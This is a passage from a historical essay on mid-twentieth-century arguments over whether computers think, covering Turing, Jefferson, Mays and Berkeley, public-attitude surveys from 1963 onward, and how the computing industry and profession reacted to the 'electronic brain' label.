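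The last two speakers mostly avoided the question. Freddie Williams talked about memory hardware, and Maurice Wilkes talked about the scientific uses of EDSAC, which he had designed. Wilkes had been bolder with reporters, predicting that EDSAC might solve "philosophical problems too complicated for the human mind", according to *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Oxford University Press. On the radio he reminded listeners that nobody had yet programmed a computer to play bridge.

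Other BBC speakers were similarly divided. In June 1950 the physicist Donald MacKay explained binary numbers and computer storage to show how much a computer differed from a mind. Jones objects that this proves little, because nobody knew whether the basic operations of a brain would look any more impressive. That autumn the zoologist J. Z. Young told listeners that the brain might work like an adding machine in some ways. Jones concludes that physical scientists tended to see computers as mere calculators, while biologists found them useful models of the brain. He counts Turing and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson as exceptions. Two prominent exceptions among so few speakers make the pattern rather weak.

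Lovelace's objection is weaker against Berkeley than against Turing, because Berkeley's definition of thinking does not require originality. He counts adding 12 and 8 as thinking, though it involves nothing original. Hartree could have accepted nearly everything Berkeley wrote about how the machines worked, but he reserved the word "thinking" for planning a calculation, while Berkeley also applied it to carrying the calculation out. Ordinary usage supports Berkeley here, since a child who does long division by a method learned at school is surely thinking.

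By 2026 Hartree's claim that people must do all the thinking beforehand no longer held. On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, and Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it drew on ideas from a distant field. In August *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), reported that an OpenAI model had solved ten more open problems, in one case by a new construction. People had built and trained these models but had not worked out the solutions for them. This does not settle whether the models think, because some of Turing's critics would have denied that any machine could think, however original its results.

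### Sonnets and feelings

Jefferson, of Manchester University, was one of those critics. In a London lecture on 9 June 1949, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", he said he would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", not by putting symbols together at random, and know that it had written it. He said no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. He imagined a mechanical tortoise, like those the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter was building, that shied away from bright lights and loud noises. He thought it might fool people, but that a real tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate".

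Turing first answered jokingly, telling *The Times* that the comparison was perhaps a little unfair because the best audience for a machine's sonnet would be another machine. In 1950 he replied seriously that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking, then the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. This leads to solipsism, the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind. Turing wrote that people avoid endless arguments about this by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

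Turing then imagined an oral examination of a machine that has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day in its first line. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as "an easy contrivance".

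In *Can Machines Think?*, the Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays thought that Turing had misunderstood Jefferson. He reasoned that people can know their own feelings directly and other people's indirectly, so Jefferson did not have to choose between solipsism and Turing's test. On Mays's reading, Jefferson was claiming that a sonnet shows thought only if thoughts and feelings produced it, and good answers about the sonnet do not show what produced those answers.

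Mays is right about solipsism. People have reasons to believe in one another's feelings besides what others say, such as having similar bodies and childhoods, and these reasons do not apply to a computer. But the examination Mays called irrelevant is good evidence of whether someone understands a poem, which is why teachers use examinations like it. It is much poorer evidence of whether they felt anything when they wrote the poem. Turing admitted that consciousness was mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

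Berkeley's definition leaves out feelings. He could have told Jefferson that nobody needs to feel anything to add 12 and 8, which is a good answer for sums. His remark about a dog or horse that could add helps him less than it seems to, because people already believe that dogs and horses feel. Someone who agreed with Jefferson could accept that an adding horse thinks and still deny that an adding machine does.

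### What "machine" and "thinking" mean

Mays also objected to the phrase "thinking machine". The *Oxford English Dictionary* defined a machine as a combination of moving parts "as contrasted with a being having life, consciousness and will", so it is almost a contradiction to say that a machine thinks. Mays admitted that the puzzle was in a sense "of our own making". If engineers built something that behaved just like a person, he would rather give it a new name, such as "robot", than stretch the old words. He compared this to inventing a new name for a vehicle halfway between a car and a motorcycle. In a review of Turing's radio talk, Martin Armstrong of *The Listener* also complained of "a misuse of words".

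Turing had tried to avoid this objection from the start. He wrote that if the meanings of "machine" and "think" depended on common usage, a Gallup poll could answer the question "Can machines think?", which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a test based on a party game. A man and a woman sit in another room and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, while she tries to help the interrogator identify them correctly. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's place.

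Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. In 1948 he had preferred chess, an easier test than conversation. Gonçalves argues that he changed his mind after Jefferson stressed the importance of speech and the philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess as a game whose rules people could fully specify.

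Both Berkeley and Turing judged a machine by what it does, but Berkeley's standard is far lower. A desk calculator thinks by his definition and would fail Turing's test at once. Turing held that passing his test was enough to count as thinking, but that a machine that failed might still think in some way of its own. This makes his position easier to defend, since it does not imply that telephones think. However, it also means that failing the test cannot settle whether ENIAC or Simon, the machines Berkeley wanted to describe, could think.

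Mays's reply to Turing also applies to Berkeley. He argued that a machine should be judged by how it gets its result, since a man who picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin in a newspaper has not exercised judgement. The example shows why a single success is not enough, but it is less effective against Turing's test, because someone using a pin would not keep picking winners. Mays also argued that a machine's symbols mean nothing until a person interprets them, so that it thinks "only by proxy". Berkeley's account of Simon's numbers is weak for the same reason.

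The dictionary argument is the weakest of Mays's points, because dictionaries record how people speak, and that changes. Turing believed it would change enough by the end of the century that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". Mays replied that what mattered was how people used the words in his own day. Claude Shannon told The Saturday Evening Post that the machines would force people either to admit that thinking could be mechanized or to narrow their idea of thinking.

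Mays noticed that Turing had redefined "thinking" but kept using other words from human life, such as "punishment" and "homework", without redefining them. He quoted a warning from Hartree's book that applying words like "memory", "choice" and "judgment" to machines could cause misunderstanding. Hartree had himself credited computers with "a limited amount of judgement" on the radio in 1946.

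## What the language did to public belief and to the profession

The critics also objected on practical grounds, because they thought people who took "electronic brain" literally would expect too much of computers or fear them. Martin argues that newspapers did raise hopes that the new brains would solve all sorts of problems, and that the public became disillusioned and even distrustful when the machines fell short. Some of the early hopes were high. In March 1946 the *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* printed a cartoon of government officials in front of ENIAC, waiting for the answer to a problem about prices and wages.

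### The 1963 survey

The main evidence about what the public believed comes from a May 1963 interview survey of 3,000 people chosen as a cross-section of the American public. Robert Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes for IBM, described the results in the trade magazine Datamation in December 1966 and in an academic paper, "Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution", in 1970.

Lee asked people how much they agreed with various statements about computers, and found two sets of statements that the same people tended to accept together. One set described the computer as a beneficial tool, the other as an "awesome thinking machine". The two were independent, so people who thought computers useful were about as likely as anyone else to find them uncanny.

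Martin quotes five statements from the second set. Two are about thinking: that computers "can think like a human being thinks", and that they "sort of make you feel that machines can be smarter than people". The others are that "there is no limit to what these machines can do", that they "are so amazing that they stagger your imagination", and that "electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening". These three measure awe or fear more than belief about thinking. A person could be amazed by a computer, as many engineers were, and still be sure that it did not think. The last statement also uses the disputed name, so agreeing that the machines were frightening meant accepting that they were "electronic brain machines".

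Lee wrote in Datamation that the favourable view was dominant. People thought computers were useful to business, science and the space program, and understood fairly well that they were general-purpose tools for solving problems. But he also found a common mistaken belief that a computer could solve any problem, that it always gave the right answer, or that it was a kind of "superbrain" which thought as humans do. People understood very little about programs or the people who wrote them, which Hartree and Mauchly had tried to explain in 1946. Lee called this ignorance dangerous because it led to "an unhealthy sense of awe".

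It is hard to say how many people felt this awe. Lee kept to "simple qualitative terms" in the magazine, and Martin writes only that "a significant number" of people held such views.

### Later surveys

Martin cites three more surveys, from 1971, 1981 and 1991, and says they also found many people who regarded computers as awesome thinking machines. The American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), an umbrella body for the computing profession, carried out the 1971 survey with *Time* magazine. A notice in the magazine *Computer*, *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), probably refers to it. Most Americans in that survey thought computers were improving life, but there was serious concern in several areas.

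The 1981 survey, in which P. R. Morrison repeated Lee's study with students at the University of New England in Australia, fits Martin's summary less well. Noble and O'Connor report in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (1986) that the strongest pattern in the students' answers was worry that computers would take jobs, dehumanize people, prove unreliable and gain power over individual lives. A person can have all of these fears without believing that a computer thinks.

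Noble and O'Connor put several of Lee's statements to users of the same university's library in 1984 and collected 271 usable sets of answers. Low scores apparently meant agreement. The statement that computers were very important to the space program averaged 1.8, while "There is no limit to what these computers can do" averaged 5.4, so most respondents probably rejected it. But the respondents had chosen to fill in a questionnaire on a computer terminal, so they were hardly typical of the public.

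The clearest figures come from a survey published by the Government of Canada (1972), in which 60 per cent of respondents saw the computer as an efficient mathematical machine and about one in five as "another appliance". Only 16 per cent saw it as an intelligent machine, and fewer than half of those, or under 8 per cent of all respondents, thought it more intelligent than the average person. Canadians in the early 1970s may have differed from Americans in 1963, but these figures are a reason not to assume that "a significant number" meant a large one.

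### Did newspapers cause these beliefs?

The surveys show that some people thought of computers as brains, but not where they got the idea. The best support for Martin's explanation is Lee's observation that few people had ever seen a computer, and that most knew of them from newspaper stories and television events such as election broadcasts.

People could have got their misconceptions about computers from many places besides newspapers. Lee suspected that the computer industry, "in our enthusiasm", had contributed to them. Martin herself cites William Aspray and Donald Beaver, who studied thirty years of computer advertising and concluded that it had a significant effect on what people thought computers were and could do. She also quotes a 1961 speech by the president of Remington Rand, a computer manufacturer, who repeated a saying that one top American physicist with a large computer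 could out-produce 1,000 Russian engineers. The claim is as extravagant as most of the ENIAC headlines, though it does not use the word "brain".

Press coverage also varied. Martin says that the press had "consistently presented" computers as awesome thinking machines for 20 years before Lee's survey, but the headlines she analysed date from 1946 and 1947. By the 1960s popular magazines also carried denials, such as Science News' *Electronic Computers Are Not "Think" Machines* (1961). Burck (1964) was still asking *Fortune* readers *Will the computer outwit man?* But Time's *Technology*, a 1965 article on "the cybernated generation", reported that most scientists now thought people had overstated the likeness between computers and brains. An expert from the computer maker Honeywell told the magazine that a computer would be "at about the level of an amoeba".

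Comparing age groups gives a rough test of Martin's explanation. If the headlines of the 1940s had a lasting effect, people old enough to have read them should be more inclined than the young to see computers as brains. The evidence is mixed. In a survey by the hobbyist magazine Creative Computing (1976), 80 per cent of adults but only 57 per cent of young people agreed that computers were best suited to repetitive, monotonous tasks, which is the opposite of what Martin's explanation predicts. The Canadian survey fits her explanation better, since it was teenagers and children who tended to see the computer as just another appliance. It also found that some French-speaking respondents thought of the computer as a "super machine", and that people in Montreal knew much less about computers than people in Toronto. Perhaps people who know little about computers are more likely to believe they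 are electronic brains, whatever they have read.

In 1965 the historian Oscar Handlin, whom Martin quotes, offered a more general explanation, which would apply to computers whatever they were called. He thought the public knew what machines did but not how they worked, and therefore regarded them with a "mixture of dread and anticipation".

Martin's own position is less firm than her thesis. She calls the ENIAC headlines "a major factor" in how people saw computers for decades, but she also accepts media researcher Joseph Klapper's finding that the press is "a contributing, but not a primary, cause" of what people believe. The second statement is easier to defend. Newspapers made "brain" a familiar name for a computer and probably helped some people believe it was accurate. Showing more than that would have required comparing people who saw the headlines with similar people who did not.

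She also suggests that the excitement over ENIAC helped computers to spread, and that the idea of an awesome thinking machine may have made people slower to accept them at work. Both could be true if the publicity excited buyers and frightened their employees. Either way, computers spread quickly. The head of Remington Rand said in 1961 that more than 5,000 were in operation, 15 years after there had been almost none.

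### How the profession reacted

Many people who built and used computers disliked the name "brain". In 1950 The Saturday Evening Post reported that calling the machines "mechanical brains" infuriated "a good many of their creators". Paul Armer headed the computing department at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. He later recalled that when the press began to write about giant brains, he and other builders and users rushed to say that computers do not think.

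He wrote this in "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines", a RAND paper that an old bibliography reproduced by Ptak (2011) dates to 30 September 1960. By then he had come to regret the reaction. Researchers had started to write programs that proved theorems and played games, and Armer thought that hostility to the idea of machine intelligence was holding this work back. He tried to answer some of the usual objections, but he mainly asked people who were sure that machines could not think to at least let others investigate the question. He suggested treating intelligence as a continuum, on which a machine could rank low without anyone having to decide whether it really thought.

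Armer was well placed to know what computer people said to one another, but he was arguing on behalf of a research field, and he did not measure how much work the hostility had prevented. Some work had gone ahead despite it. Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had worked on some of the field's first programs at RAND itself, and Arthur Samuel had written one at IBM that played checkers.

The business-machine industry had a different reason to dislike the name, because it was selling computers to offices full of people who were afraid of them. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* reports that in 2000 the historian Charles Yood found boxes of cartoons, magazine articles and press releases about this fear in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee that the company does not pay him to think, because "We've got an electronic brain for that!!!" In the 1957 film *Desk Set*, an engineer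 installs a computer in a television network's research department. The computer then issues dismissal notices to the whole research staff, the head of the network and the engineer, who is not on the payroll.

Yood says these fears forced the industry into a "full-scale public relations campaign", including testimony before Congress, to persuade people that the electronic brain would not destroy their jobs. The Penn State article does not identify who testified or when, so the campaign's size and effect are hard to judge. The campaign's message was roughly correct about dismissals. In a 1961 Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 20 companies, only nine of the 2,800 employees affected by a large computer had lost their jobs. But Yood adds that some companies moved people to other departments and counted on women leaving when they married or became pregnant, so jobs could disappear without dismissals.

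Yood thinks the image of the giant brain was perhaps the biggest reason that computers took so long to reach their potential in business. His own evidence suggests other reasons that seem at least as important. The machines of the early 1950s could do little more in an office than simple work such as payrolls, business decisions proved difficult to program, and senior executives did not want to hand over their data to young computer managers. Efficiency experts were asking employees to explain their jobs step by step, so employees could see that they might be replaced without reading it in a newspaper. Salesmen had also promised savings that the computers did not deliver, which explains the disappointment of the late 1950s more simply than the word "brain" does.

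### Was there much objection?

All this seems hard to reconcile with Tympas's view that people accustomed to brainy calculators made little objection to thinking computers. He notes that ENIAC even looked like the network analyzers that power engineers used between the wars.

Specialists did object to the name, as Armer recalled, but the fears Yood describes were not objections to it. A clerk who feared that an electronic brain would take over the office may well have believed the name. So Tympas could be right about the public, even though many employees were unhappy about the machines. His explanation, that people had grown used to intelligent machines, is less convincing. The slide rule may have had a reputation for intelligence, but nobody expected it to run a payroll. If people had been used to such machines, they should have taken computers calmly, but the people Lee surveyed often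 called them "amazing", "fantastic" and "astounding".

### Control or reassurance

Berkeley thought people had good reason to worry about thinking machines. In chapter 12 of *Giant Brains* he argued that society would have to control them, and he recalled two stories about creations that turn on their makers, *Frankenstein* and Karel Čapek's robot play *R.U.R.* He started from the book's premise that machines can handle information. Engineers could connect such a machine to equipment that senses and acts, producing a robot that could do a person's job or guide a weapon. These machines could relieve people of much mental drudgery, but they could also throw many out of work and make wars more destructive. Berkeley argued for control because the outcome would depend on who ran the machines and what they wanted.

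Calling a computer only a tool makes this kind of control seem less urgent, and some of the denials were clearly meant to reassure. The Saturday Evening Post printed a picture of IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson, with a caption saying he "reassures us that machines won't replace mortal scientists". In the same article, Aiken called computers "timesaving tools, pure and simple" and promised there would never be a substitute for the mathematician. Lee, who wanted the public to give up the idea of a superbrain, worked for the largest computer manufacturer.

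It would be unfair to explain all the denials this way. Hartree was a university physicist with no computers to sell, and he gave technical reasons and kept to them for years. Mauchly told a school pupil in a letter that bigger and faster machines would make it "more necessary, not less" for the country to train students in mathematics, which was reassuring but also sensible.

Saying that computers were not brains did not address fears about jobs, because a machine does not have to think to replace someone who is paid to do arithmetic. The Army had employed people to calculate its firing tables, and ENIAC could do that work.
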